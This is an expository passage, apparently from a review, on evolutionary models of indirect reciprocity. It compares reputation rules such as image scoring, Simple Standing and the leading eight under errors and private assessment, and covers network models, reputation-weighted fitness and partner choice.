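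The result also depends on how the chance of another round changes with age. In the example, discriminators refuse most often in the last round, when a bad reputation can no longer hurt them. If the chance of another round were the same at every age, a refusal would have the same benefit and risk whenever it happened, and growing knowledge would give discriminators no advantage. The defence therefore requires that the chance of another round fall as players age, which is realistic for people but is not assumed in many of the standard models.

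The opposite assumption works too. If discriminators refuse to help strangers and knowledge shrinks with age, discriminators again refuse more often late in life. Brandt and Sigmund remark that both versions imply people should become less generous as they get older.

### Tolerance of single refusals

Under image scoring with a last-action mark, a single refusal gives a player a bad reputation. In *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, Berger (2011) instead has the donor learn of two randomly chosen past actions of the recipient and refuse to help only if both were refusals. Berger calls this rule tolerant scoring. It is still first-order, because the donor does not consider whom the recipient refused.

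Tolerance stops bad reputations from spreading. Let $p$ be the share of past encounters in which players helped, and $\epsilon$ the probability that intended help fails. With one observation, discriminators help with probability $(1-\epsilon)p$, which is always less than $p$, so cooperation dies out. With two observations and one tolerated refusal, the probability is

$$(1-\epsilon)\left[1-(1-p)^2\right],$$

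and the rate of help settles at $2 - 1/(1-\epsilon)$. For failure rates of 5% this is 94.7%, almost as high as the 95% that players would reach if they always tried to help.

Berger's original analysis considered only unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tolerant discriminators. In an earlier version, Berger (2010), in a talk also titled *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity*, concluded that in the long run everyone discriminates and mostly cooperates. Berger and Grüne later extended the model to any number of observed actions and allowed every possible level of tolerance. With two observations, their results imply that tolerant discriminators are evolutionarily stable if

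$$1-(1-\epsilon)^2 < \frac{c}{b} < 1-(1-2\epsilon)^2.$$

If $b$ is three times $c$, the failure rate must be between about 9% and 18%. Fewer failures make the strategy less stable because, when nearly everyone has a clean record, a player can refuse a few more recipients with little risk that a donor will see two refusals at once. Stricter discriminators, who refuse anyone with even one observed refusal, then earn more than tolerant ones. Above the upper limit, a stable mixture of tolerant discriminators and unconditional cooperators takes over, as long as fewer than half of all attempts to help fail.

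Within the stable range, the margins are small. The table shows what each strategy would earn among tolerant discriminators for $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and a failure rate of 10%.

| Strategy | How often it helps | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant discriminator | 88.9% | 1.778 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 90.0% | 1.773 |
| Strict discriminator | 71.1% | 1.764 |
| Unconditional defector | 0% | 0 |

Defectors do very badly, but the other two strategies come within 1% of the tolerant discriminators, so in a small population chance could easily outweigh selection.

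The stability also depends on which competitors the model allows. Berger and Grüne include only players who decide by counting the recipient's refusals. A player who ignored the recipient's record and helped at random 81% of the time would earn about 1.79, slightly more than a tolerant discriminator. Clark and colleagues' objection therefore still applies, because the help a player later receives depends on how often it refuses, not on whom it refuses. Tolerance greatly reduces what a player loses by refusing, but it gives the player no reason to refuse defectors in particular.

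Under Generous Scoring, another first-order rule, observers always count help as good and count a refusal as good with a probability chosen so that helping and refusing yield the same expected payoff. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ without errors, that probability is two-thirds, so a refusal saves 1 but carries a one-in-three risk of losing 3. Glynatsi and colleagues show that every strategy gets the same payoff against a population of discriminators using this rule. Refusing a defector no longer lowers a player's expected payoff, but selection does not stop other strategies from drifting in.

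### Simple records in other games

Clark and colleagues change the game itself. In the donation game, helping costs $c$ whatever the partner does. They study a general prisoner's dilemma, in which both players act at the same time and the cost of cooperating can depend on the partner's action. The payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | $-l$ |
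| **Player defects** | $1+g$ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by $g$ if the partner cooperates and by $l$ if the partner defects. A player's record is the number of times it has defected, and nobody knows whom it defected against. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than $K$ defections on record, and otherwise both defect. Anyone who reaches $K$ defections has a bad record for life. Because of noise, cooperation sometimes counts as a defection.

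Defecting against a player with a bad record still damages one's own record, as under image scoring, but it is worthwhile because the partner is about to defect. If $l$ is larger than $g$, a player gives up more by cooperating with a bad partner than with a good one, so the same future reward can justify cooperating with good partners but not with bad ones. Mobbing a predator is such a game, because attacking alone is much more dangerous than attacking together.

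The exact condition, for long lives and little noise, is

$$g < \frac{l}{1+l}.$$

Two requirements must both hold. First, players with a clean record must not want to cheat a cooperative partner, which requires the share $m$ of players with good records to be larger than $g$. Second, players who are one defection away from a bad record must still be willing to defect against a bad partner. Such a player can expect $m/(1-m)$ more rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth 1, before it next meets a bad partner. It defects as intended only if these rounds are worth less than $l$ in total, so $m$ must be below $l/(1+l)$. Both requirements can hold only if $g$ is also below $l/(1+l)$.

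For $g = 0.5$ and $l = 2.5$, at most 71% of players can have good records. Cooperation requires both players to have one, so at most about half of all encounters end in mutual cooperation. The number of tolerated defections, $K$, has to suit the conditions. If $K$ is too low, noise gives nearly everyone a bad record, and if it is too high, players with clean records can defect safely for a long time.

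The donation game never meets the condition $g < l/(1+l)$, because rescaling it in this way gives $g = l = c/(b-c)$, and $l/(1+l)$ is always smaller than $l$. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, $g$ is 0.5 and would have to be below one third. Clark and colleagues show that records of a player's own actions cannot support cooperation in this game as a strict equilibrium, in which following the strategy is always the single best choice. Their defence of simple records therefore does not answer the objection for the donation game, in which Nowak and Sigmund first proposed image scoring.

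Records that include the partner's action can sustain more outcomes, even if they omit the partner's reputation. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that such records can sustain any action that gives players more than the minimum they could secure for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes cooperation, whatever the values of $g$ and $l$.

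## When observers miss actions, make mistakes or disagree

Standing rules protect discriminators who refuse to help defectors, but only if observers know who the defectors are. An observer can miss an action or mistake help for a refusal. If another observer saw the same action correctly, the two can disagree about the player. Missed actions let defectors collect help for longer. If the whole population shares a misreading, a standing rule limits the harm to one player, who can recover by helping someone. Disagreements can grow, because each observer judges later refusals by its own view of the recipient.

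### Missed actions

Nowak and Sigmund also ran a version of their simulations in which only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen players saw each act. Each player kept its own scores for the others and scored anyone it knew nothing about as 0. The benefit was again ten times the cost, and the number of encounters rose in proportion to group size, so a player always had about 20 per generation.

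In the long run, cooperative strategies (those that help strangers) made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

Group size matters because ten observers are half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. A discriminator that requires a score of at least 0 will turn away a defector if it has seen the defector refuse to help even once. About halfway through its life, when a defector has refused five times, the chance that the discriminator has seen at least one refusal is roughly $1-(1-10/n)^5$ in a group of $n$ players.

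| Group size | Chance of having seen a refusal | Discriminators needed to spread | Cooperative strategies in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97% | about 2 | 90% |
| 50 | 67% | about 8 | 47% |
| 100 | 41% | about 27 | 18% |

All three chances are well above $c/b$, which is 10% here, so the condition $q > c/b$ does not explain the difference. A better explanation is the smallest share of discriminators that can gain ground, which the third column gives using the earlier formula with 20 rounds and the chances in the second column as $q$. The numbers are rough because the formula treats knowledge as constant, whereas in the simulations it grows during each generation. But once defectors have taken over, mutation and chance can produce two discriminators far more easily than 27.

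Small groups had other advantages in this comparison. Their composition changes faster by chance. With 20 players, each pair also met about once per generation, so some players met someone who had already refused them, which adds a little direct reciprocity. With 100 players, a pair met about once in five generations. Nowak and Sigmund conclude that larger groups need more encounters per player to keep defectors in check.

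### Mistakes that everyone shares

If everyone learns about actions from the same source, a misreading gives all observers the same wrong view. They still agree on whether later refusals are justified. The exact stability conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues apply to this case. Let $R_C$ be the probability that a donor has a good reputation after helping a given recipient, $R_D$ the probability after refusing, and $V$ the value of a good reputation. Helping is the better choice if

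$$(R_C - R_D)\,V > c,$$

and refusing is better if the left-hand side is below $c$.

Errors reduce the difference between $R_C$ and $R_D$. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good reputation from $\mu$ to $1-\mu$. With a 10% error rate, the chance rises from 10% to 90%, so helping earns 80% of the value of a good reputation. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, that value equals the benefit $b$, so $b$ must exceed 1.25 times the cost.

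Some third-order rules tolerate more error because a bad reputation lasts longer under them. Researchers label the leading eight L1 to L8, with Simple Standing as L3 and Stern Judging as L6. The most robust in Glynatsi and colleagues' calculations is L7, which has the same effect on reputations as Staying, so a bad donor has to wait for a good recipient before it can recover. If a fraction $g$ of the population is good and there are no other errors, the value of a good reputation is

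$$V = \frac{b}{1-(1-g)(1-2\mu)}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, 89% of players are good and $V$ is about $1.10b$. Cooperation is then stable if the benefit exceeds 1.14 times the cost.

All of these conditions assume that the whole population accepts the same verdict on each action, and that newcomers may differ in whom they help but judge others the same way as everyone else. Neither assumption holds under private assessment.

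### How one misreading spreads

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, use a three-player example to illustrate the problem. In a slightly longer version of their example, players A, B and C begin with good opinions of each other and all use the same rule, either Simple Standing or Stern Judging.

1. A helps B. C misreads this as a refusal and now thinks A is bad.
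2. C meets A and refuses to help. C considers this justified. A and B think A is good, so to them the refusal is unjustified, and they now think C is bad.
3. B meets C and refuses to help. A and B consider this justified. C still has a good opinion of itself, so it now thinks B is bad.

After one misreading, A and B think well of each other and badly of C, while C thinks well only of itself, even though everyone has followed the rule throughout.

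The outcome depends on how the rule judges help for a bad recipient. Suppose A helps B again, and this time C sees it correctly. Under Simple Standing, help always counts as good, so C changes its mind about A even though it still thinks B is bad. Once B has helped A in return, C thinks well of both. C will then help the next player it meets, which restores its own reputation. Under Stern Judging, helping a bad player is wrong, so C sees A's help for B as further evidence against A. The disagreement lasts until another mistake happens to undo it.

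Image scoring does not spread disagreement in this way, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation. All three players, including C itself, would mark C down for refusing A, so bad reputations spread instead. The players would disagree only about A, and only until they had all correctly seen A's next action.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) measured how much disagreement adds to the original errors. In its simulations of 90 players, a third used L1, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Observers misread 5% of actions, but L1 players thought each other bad 11.6% of the time, so errors directly caused less than half of these bad opinions.

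Forgiving observers made matters worse. When L1 players gave a good mark in 5% of the cases where their rule called for a bad one, they thought each other bad 12.5% of the time and thought well of defectors 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. An observer who forgives a defector will later think badly of players who refuse to help it. Schmid and colleagues found a small improvement when players instead occasionally helped someone they thought was bad without changing their opinion. L1 players then thought each other bad 10.9% of the time.

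### Which rules survive private assessment

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculated how common disagreements become in a large population under each of the 16 second-order rules. In their model, everyone sees every action, and each observer independently assigns the wrong reputation with probability $\mu$. They describe each player by $p$, the share of the population that thinks the player is good.

Stern Judging fails completely. If a donor helps or refuses a recipient whom a share $p$ thinks is good, the share that then thinks the donor is good, $p'$, satisfies on average

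$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = \pm(1-2\mu)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

with a plus sign for help and a minus sign for refusal. Each action therefore brings opinion closer to an even split. With 10% errors, a donor who helps someone 90% of players think is good will be good in the eyes of 82%. Someone who helps that donor will be good in the eyes of 76%, and so on towards 50%. Rarer errors only slow this down.

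In the end, half the population thinks well of any given player, including unconditional defectors. Donors help half the recipients they meet, whoever they are. A defector receives as much help as anyone else and gives none, so it earns more than players who help, whatever the benefit of receiving help.

Under Simple Standing, a share $1-\mu$ of the population considers a donor good after an act of help, whatever they think of the recipient. Each act of help therefore restores near-agreement about the donor. Refusals still cause disagreement, but they are rare. When errors are infrequent, about $1-2\mu$ of the population considers the average player good. Misreadings directly account for one $\mu$. The other comes from donors who refuse to help a well-regarded recipient because they mistakenly think the recipient is bad. Almost everyone then considers these donors bad. With an error rate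 of 1%, about 98% of encounters still end in help.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that, with 10% errors, Simple Standing resists invasion by all 15 other rules if $b/c$ is between about 1.9 and 4.4. Players who use image scoring can invade below this range, and players who intend to give everyone a good reputation can invade above it. The only other stable rules are Shunning, under which hardly anyone helps, and a rule of giving everyone a bad reputation.

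The upper limit depends on the model's assumption that newcomers who intend to think well of everyone also make assessment errors. They therefore refuse one recipient in ten at random, which damages their reputation. An unconditional cooperator who helped every time would already do better than Simple Standing players at a $b/c$ of about 2.2.

In a second paper, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, examined all of the leading eight, this time with true unconditional cooperators and defectors as newcomers. The eight rules differ in how they judge a donor in three situations, and two of these largely determine how much cooperation survives:

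| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Cooperation when assessment errors are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | Nearly full |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | Good | Good | Good | Nearly full |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Nearly full |
| L7 | Good | Bad | Bad | Nearly full |
| L2 | Bad | Good | Bad | About 80% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | About 80% |
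| L6 (Stern Judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | Half or less |
| L8 | Bad | Bad | Bad | Half or less |

If a good donor stays good after helping a bad recipient, observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor. Under L2 and L5, the donor becomes bad instead, so disagreement about the recipient at first spreads to the donor. But observers who think the donor is bad will change their minds when it next helps anyone, which keeps cooperation fairly high. L6 and L8 have neither of these safeguards.

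L1, L3, L4 and L7 promote agreement but also give unconditional cooperators the best reputations. When errors are rare, an unconditional cooperator helps more often than the other players by a fraction $2\mu$, which lowers its payoff by $2\mu c$. It also receives help more often by a fraction $\mu$, which raises its payoff by $\mu b$. It therefore does better whenever the benefit $b$ is more than twice the cost $c$, so these four rules are stable only if $b/c$ lies between 1 and 2, even when errors are extremely rare.

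L2 and L5 resist unconditional cooperators over a wider range because they penalise anyone who helps a player with a widespread bad reputation. L8 keeps out defectors only if the benefit is more than about five to ten times the cost, and L6 never keeps them out.

These results apply to large populations that already use a rule and face a few newcomers. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues simulated small populations, where chance also matters, and concluded that the leading eight fail under private assessment. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict with their own results to this difference in method. A rule may resist rare defectors but be unable to spread again once defectors have taken over.

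### Why a longer scale helps

In the three-player example, a single misreading was enough to make C refuse A. Schmid and colleagues (2023) remove this sensitivity by using integer scores. Each observer still judges an action by one of the leading eight rules, but then moves the donor's score up or down by one point on a scale from −5 to +5. Anyone with a score of 0 or above counts as good.

If everyone starts at +5, C's misreading lowers A's score to +4. C still counts A as good and helps it at their next meeting, so nobody has a reason to think badly of C. C would refuse A only after six misreadings in a row.

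Longer reputation scales make wrong opinions much rarer in the long run, and disagreements that never affect behaviour cannot spread. Suppose a player always deserves a good mark and an observer misreads 5% of its actions. With a simple good/bad mark, the observer thinks the player is bad 5% of the time. This falls to about 0.3% on a scale of −1, 0 and +1, and to about one time in 47 million on a scale from −5 to +5. If the observer misreads 10% of actions, the figure for the −5 to +5 scale is about one in 530,000.

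In simulations with fixed shares of each strategy, players using any of the leading eight rules judged others more accurately with these scores. When strategies could spread, the scores helped only four of the rules much. Schmid and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which players could use one of the leading eight, always cooperate or always defect. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, and observers saw 90% of actions and misread 5% of those.

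L1, L2 and L7 each made up more than 80% of the population in the long run and produced cooperation rates of almost 90%. L8 reached almost 70% of the population, although it had produced no cooperation with good/bad marks. L3, L4, L5 and L6 hardly spread. Cooperation stayed above 80% under L1, L2 and L7 even when observers misread 10% of actions.

The successful rules differ from the failed ones in the last judgment in the table. L3 to L6 give a bad donor a good mark for refusing a bad recipient, so defectors gain good reputations by refusing each other. Discriminators face the same obstacle under public assessment. A longer scale does not help, because the problem is the rule itself and not a misreading. Schmid and colleagues therefore propose that successful rules must also not be gullible in this way.

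Simple Standing thus does well in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's analysis but badly in these simulations. It can protect cooperation against a few newcomers but does not easily establish it among defectors. L1 and L7 do well by both standards, so they are stronger candidates than either second-order rule.

Even with scores, the successful rules are not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because unconditional cooperators can drift in and let defectors return, as in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles. Cooperation is common in the simulations mainly because L1, L2, L7 and L8 are good at displacing defectors again.

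A scale can also be too long. A player who has reached +5 and then begins to defect can refuse six good recipients before anyone counts it as bad, while still collecting help. In the simulations, cooperation under the four successful rules was highest at an intermediate number of levels, fewer than the eleven used in the main runs. L2 was unusual in that a very short scale harmed it, with its share of the population falling from 89% with good/bad marks to 46% with three levels.

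### When experience and reputation conflict

People often know both a partner's reputation and how that partner has treated them, and the two can conflict. For example, a colleague with an excellent reputation may have treated them badly. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) studies how to act in such cases.

Their players live in small neighbourhoods within a large population. They play some games with neighbours, and everyone in a neighbourhood has seen and remembers each member's latest action there. They play the other games with strangers, whom they know only by a public reputation. This reputation follows image scoring and reflects actions towards both neighbours and strangers.

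In the simplest strategy, players help neighbours whose last local action was help and help strangers who have a good reputation. This combination can resist both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, which discriminators under image scoring alone cannot do. Unconditional cooperators do worse in games with neighbours, because they help more often than the neighbours help them. Defectors do worse in games with strangers, who recognise their bad reputation. The mixture of games has to include enough of both. With neighbourhoods of two players, a suitable mixture exists if

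$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the probability that intended help fails. If both error rates are 10%, the benefit must exceed about 1.4 times the cost. Larger neighbourhoods make a suitable mixture harder to find, and in some cases none exists.

Kawakatsu and colleagues then let players use both pieces of information about a neighbour. Cooperation was highest when players refused only neighbours with both a bad reputation and a recent refusal. Errors explain much of this advantage. If each piece of information independently made a blameless partner look bad 10% of the time, a player who refused at any bad sign would turn away 19% of blameless partners, while one who required two bad signs would turn away 1%. The gain in the model is smaller because one local refusal can produce both bad signs.

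Overlooking a neighbour's bad behaviour usually raised cooperation more than overlooking their bad reputation, except among players who were already very forgiving and rarely made errors.

Forgiveness also affects whether a strategy can keep out both unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. When both error rates were about 1%, the strategies that failed to do so were strict. With error rates of 20% and neighbourhoods of two, the most forgiving strategies failed instead, because defectors often received a good reputation by mistake and forgiving neighbours then helped them. In neighbourhoods of three, the strategies that failed were again strict, even at the higher error rates.

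The case for forgiveness therefore depends on how reliable the information is and how many neighbours share it. It also depends on reputations being public. In this model, a player's own experience may contradict a neighbour's reputation, but all players agree on what that reputation is, so the disagreements that undermine Stern Judging cannot arise.

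## Reputation on networks: who is copied and who is chosen as a partner

So far, reputation has mattered because discriminators act on it. Many network models have no discriminators, and each player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Reputation then has no effect on payoffs, as the formulas for $z = 0$ showed, so it has to influence evolution in some other way. Some models add reputation to the fitness that players compare when they copy each other, or make players more likely to copy reputable neighbours. In others, players choose their partners by reputation, or reputation determines which game two neighbours play.

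A network alone may do very little for cooperation. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017) placed 400 players on a ring, where they played the donation game with their nearest neighbours. With only unconditional cooperators and defectors, cooperation stayed about as rare as mutation alone would make it, however many neighbours each player had. Adding discriminators raised cooperation. When everyone shared one view of each player and the benefit was large, Simple Standing and Stern Judging led to nearly full cooperation, while image scoring reached about 80% at best.

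### Adding reputation to fitness

The imitation-mutation model of Feng and colleagues has 10,000 players on a network. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, defecting against a cooperator $1+r$, and cooperating with a defector $-r$. This is the donation game, rescaled as before, with $r = c/(b-c)$. One round goes as follows:

1. Each player plays with all its neighbours and adds up its payoffs.
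2. Its reputation, a bounded score from 0 to 2, moves up or down by one step.
3. Its fitness is its reputation multiplied by its total payoff.
4. With probability $m$ it switches strategy at random. Otherwise it picks a random neighbour and applies the Fermi formula to their fitness.

Suppose that $r = 0.3$ and everyone has four neighbours. A defector with three cooperating neighbours earns 3.9. One of those neighbours, a long-standing cooperator, also has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.7. If the defector compared only payoffs, it would copy this neighbour with probability 15% at the noise level Feng and colleagues use. But the defector's reputation is 0 and the cooperator's is 2, so their fitness values are 0 and 5.4, and the defector almost certainly copies the cooperator.

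Multiplying payoff by reputation has the drawback that a good reputation also magnifies losses. A cooperator with one cooperating and three defecting neighbours earns $1 - 3r$, which is negative when $r$ is above one third. At $r = 0.7$ it earns −1.1. If its reputation is 2, its fitness is −2.2 and it copies a defector with zero fitness 96% of the time, compared with 52% if its reputation is 0.05.

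This helps to explain why larger reputation steps increased cooperation when $r$ was below about 0.5 but reduced it when $r$ was higher. At $r = 0.7$, larger steps lowered the average fitness of cooperators much more than that of defectors.

Under this formula, a reputable player who has just started to defect is, for a while, the most attractive one to copy. If the reputable cooperator in the first example starts to defect, its payoff rises from 2.7 to 3.9, while its reputation falls by only one step, from 2 to 1.95 when the step is 0.05. Its fitness therefore rises from 5.4 to 7.6. This does not match Feng and colleagues' comparison of the harmful effect to a scandal, in which one wrong choice ruins a highly regarded person.

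Without mutation, cooperators died out at high $r$ on all three types of network (square grids, small-world networks, and scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours). With $m = 0.2$ they survived at every $r$. Feng and colleagues see a synergy between copying and mutation, because there were more cooperators than the value of $m$ would suggest. The result may also reflect random switching, which pulls any population towards an even split. If fitness had no influence on copying, half the players would cooperate at any positive $m$. With $m = 0.4$ and $r = 1$, cooperation settled at about 40%, so defectors still had the advantage and mutation partly offset it. When $r$ was small, more mutation reduced cooperation.

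### What would pay for the bonus?

Many other models add reputation to payoff instead of multiplying the two. If $h$ is the weight on reputation, fitness is

$$F = (1-h)\,\pi + h\,R.$$

If a defector with reputation 0 has a payoff 0.3 higher than that of a cooperator with reputation 1, the cooperator has the higher fitness when $h > 0.3(1-h)$, so $h$ must exceed $0.3/1.3$, or about 0.23. The threshold for $h$ rises to 0.5 for a payoff lead of 1 and to 0.75 for a lead of 3.

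Dividing the formula by $1-h$ leaves every comparison unchanged and shows what the extra term does. A player with a good reputation receives a bonus of $h/(1-h)$ on top of its payoff. In a large population with random meetings and no discriminators, where cooperators have reputation 1 and defectors 0, the replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,[h - (1-h)c].$$

The bracket does not depend on $x$, so with $c = 1$, cooperators take over from any starting point if $h$ is above one half and die out if it is below. Unlike the earlier models, this one has no minimum share of discriminators and no cycles. The bonus effectively reduces the cost of cooperating from $c$ to $c - h/(1-h)$. When this is negative, cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting, so there is no longer a dilemma.

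In Nowak and Sigmund's model, a good reputation is valuable because discriminators help those who have one, so its value falls when discriminators become rare. The bonus here stays the same even for a single cooperator that nobody helps because all its neighbours are defectors, so it matters what could provide such a bonus in the real world.

Neighbours might treat reputable players better, but then a model should include how this discrimination affects the neighbours' own payoffs. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) justifies its reputation term in this way, as representing access to cooperative partners, reciprocal relationships and future resources. But models of indirect reciprocity are meant to explain whether reputation brings these advantages, rather than assume that it does.

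An institution could also reward a good reputation. Feng and colleagues mention that people with low credit scores have difficulty getting loans. This is a plausible source of reward because a bank has its own reason to prefer reliable borrowers. It applies only where an institution can observe behaviour and gains from rewarding it.

People may also enjoy being well regarded. That enjoyment takes nothing from anyone's material payoff, but $h$ then describes a preference, and people who cared less about their reputation would get higher material payoffs. The model would need a mechanism that keeps such people from spreading.

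Under the cultural reading of fitness, the formula might just mean that people copy those they admire as well as those who earn a lot. The copier may then lose out by giving up a more profitable strategy.

### Learning agents that experiment when their reputation is low

Setting $h$ to zero is one way to find out how much depends on the bonus. Li and colleagues did this in a model where players learn from their own experience through Q-learning instead of copying others. Each player keeps an estimate of the long-run return on cooperating and another for defecting. The player usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then revises that estimate according to the result. Occasionally, the player explores by acting at random.

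How often a player explores depends on how its reputation, on a scale from 0 to 100, compares with the average of its four neighbours. With a baseline exploration rate of 2% and the strongest effect of reputation that the model allows, a player 50 points below that average explores about 12% of the time, and one 50 points above it explores about 0.3% of the time. Players with a bad reputation therefore try cooperation more often, and players with a good reputation rarely damage it by accident.

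In the main version, reputation also counts towards fitness, scaled so that its maximum equals the highest possible payoff in one round. Mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, defecting against a cooperator gives 1.5 in one set of runs, and all other outcomes give 0. In these runs, cooperating leaves a player's reputation four points higher than defecting would, which adds $0.24h$ to its fitness, while defecting adds $0.5(1-h)$ for each cooperating neighbour.

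At $h = 0.6$, cooperating is immediately better only for a player with no cooperating neighbours. In the simulations, reputable cooperators alternated with disreputable defectors in a checkerboard-like pattern, and about 60% of players cooperated. At $h = 0.9$, cooperating is better even for a player with four cooperating neighbours, and nearly everyone cooperated. The size of the bonus accounts for much of the difference in cooperation.

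Even when reputation did not count towards fitness ($h = 0$), cooperation was higher than with a fixed exploration rate if players of low reputation explored more, and lower if players of high reputation explored more. But cooperation was markedly higher when reputation also counted towards fitness.

### Copying reputable neighbours

Reputation can also affect whom players consider copying. In *Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012), each player starts with a fixed number $p$ between 0 and 1, which represents its ability to judge reputations. After playing with its neighbours, a player who may change strategy considers copying its most reputable neighbour with probability $p$ and a random neighbour otherwise.

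A defector with $p = 0.5$, three defecting neighbours and one cooperating neighbour with the best reputation considers the cooperator 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random. For a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one disreputable defector, the chance of considering the defector falls from 25% to 12.5%.

On a square grid, the temptation payoff at which cooperators died out rose from 1.066 to 1.14, where mutual cooperation earns 1. Cooperators could therefore survive when exploiting a partner earned up to 14% more than cooperating, about twice the original margin but still a small temptation. Wang and colleagues found similar improvements on small-world networks and on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

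The effect was strongest early on. In the version without reputation, defectors spread quickly through the random starting population, and only small, scattered clusters of cooperators survived. With reputation, players soon copied reputable cooperators, and clusters grew around them. The most reputable cooperators were at the centres of these clusters and less reputable ones at the edges, where they met defectors.

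*An Evolutionary Game With the Game Transitions Based on the Markov Process* (2025) uses a more gradual version, in which a player is more likely to consider a neighbour with a higher reputation. Zhang and colleagues also let reputation influence the decision to copy. In most of their runs, the probability of copying a neighbour is a weighted average of the Fermi formula for payoffs (80%) and the Fermi formula for reputations (20%).

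Reputation scores in this model often differ by dozens of points, so the second formula usually gives almost 0 or almost 1. In effect, a player has at least a 20% chance of copying a clearly more reputable neighbour, even one that earns much less. Cooperation increased steadily with the weight on reputation. Changing the maximum payoff multiplier had little effect, because most players on the grid had nearly the same multiplier.

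None of this requires an outside bonus when players merely give more attention to reputable neighbours. But this habit may put a player at a disadvantage, since someone who looked only at payoffs would more often discover that defecting earns more. Players in Wang and colleagues' model keep the same $p$ throughout, so we cannot tell from the results whether attention to reputation would evolve.

### Switching partners

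Partner choice lets unconditional cooperators avoid defectors without ever refusing to cooperate. Fu, Hauert and colleagues (2008), in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks*, studied populations in which strategies and partnerships evolve together. In this kind of model, a round has three steps:

1. Players play with their current partners, and their reputations change.
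2. Some players compare themselves with a partner and may copy its strategy.
3. Others drop the partner with the worst reputation and replace it with a nearby player of high reputation, or with a random one.

With the earlier payoffs of $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a cooperator who replaces a defector with another cooperator earns 2 per round from the link instead of −1. The defector loses 3 per round unless it finds another cooperator to exploit.

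A cooperator that drops a partner keeps its good reputation, because dropping a partner does not count as defection. This avoids the main difficulty with image scoring, where refusing to help a defector lowers one's own reputation. The cooperator also has a direct reason to leave a partner with a bad reputation, because that reputation indicates how the partner will treat it in the next round.

According to Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues showed that cooperation prevails when players can adjust both their strategies and their partnerships by reputation. Takács and colleagues report that cooperators in such a model abandon the free-riders and form a closely connected network. For this to happen, players must switch partners quickly enough. In the example, a defector with four cooperating partners earns 12, while a cooperator linked to this defector and three cooperators earns only 5,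 so the defector is more attractive to copy until the links break.

Finding a better partner may also be difficult. In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, players can search nearby without losing any payoff or give up some payoff to search the whole population. They must keep partners within a certain distance. Each search finds the most reputable available player with a certain probability and otherwise a random one. Suppose that half the population cooperates, a search succeeds 60% of the time, and the most reputable player is a cooperator. The new partner then has an 80% chance of cooperating, and replacing a defector with this partner raises the player's expected payoff by 2.4 per round. If the search reduces the player's payoff by 6, the player recovers that loss after two and a half rounds.

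### Choosing whom to help

Roberts found that choosing recipients makes a large difference in the donation game with one-way help, even though a donor gains nothing directly from choosing a cooperative recipient. His simulations had 10,000 players in groups of 100, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Each player's reputation depended only on its last action, and newcomers started with a neutral value.

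A donor considers random members of its group one at a time until it finds one with a good reputation. If it has searched for about as long as it would take to see the whole group, it must accept the last candidate and decide whether to help. Only that final decision affects the donor's reputation.

In the earlier example, player A had to help the defector B or lose its good reputation. With partner choice, A passes over B, helps someone else and keeps its good reputation. B receives nothing. A bears the cost of helping, but it keeps the later help it would have lost by refusing B, and that help is worth more than the cost.

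Choice also concentrates help on those who have earned it. Let $s$ be the share of players who choose reputable recipients and $g$ the share of players with a good reputation. If everyone is donor once per round, a player with a good reputation receives help from choosers $s/g$ times on average, and one with a bad reputation never does. A good reputation is then worth

$$V = b\,\frac{s}{g}$$

per round. If 2% of players are choosers with good reputations and all others are known defectors, $s/g$ is 1, so a good reputation is worth the full benefit $b$. With random recipients and 2% discriminators, it would be worth only $0.02b$. Choosers therefore need no large minimum share to spread, as long as they can find each other. This fits Roberts's finding that populations starting with only defectors ended up with as much cooperation as evenly mixed ones.

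| Version of Roberts's model | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Image scoring, random recipients | 52% |
| Image scoring, chosen recipients | 96% |
| Standing rule, random recipients | 85% |
| Standing rule, chosen recipients | 96% |
| Image scoring, chosen recipients, groups of four | 71% |
| Image scoring, players may evolve to choose or not | 88% |

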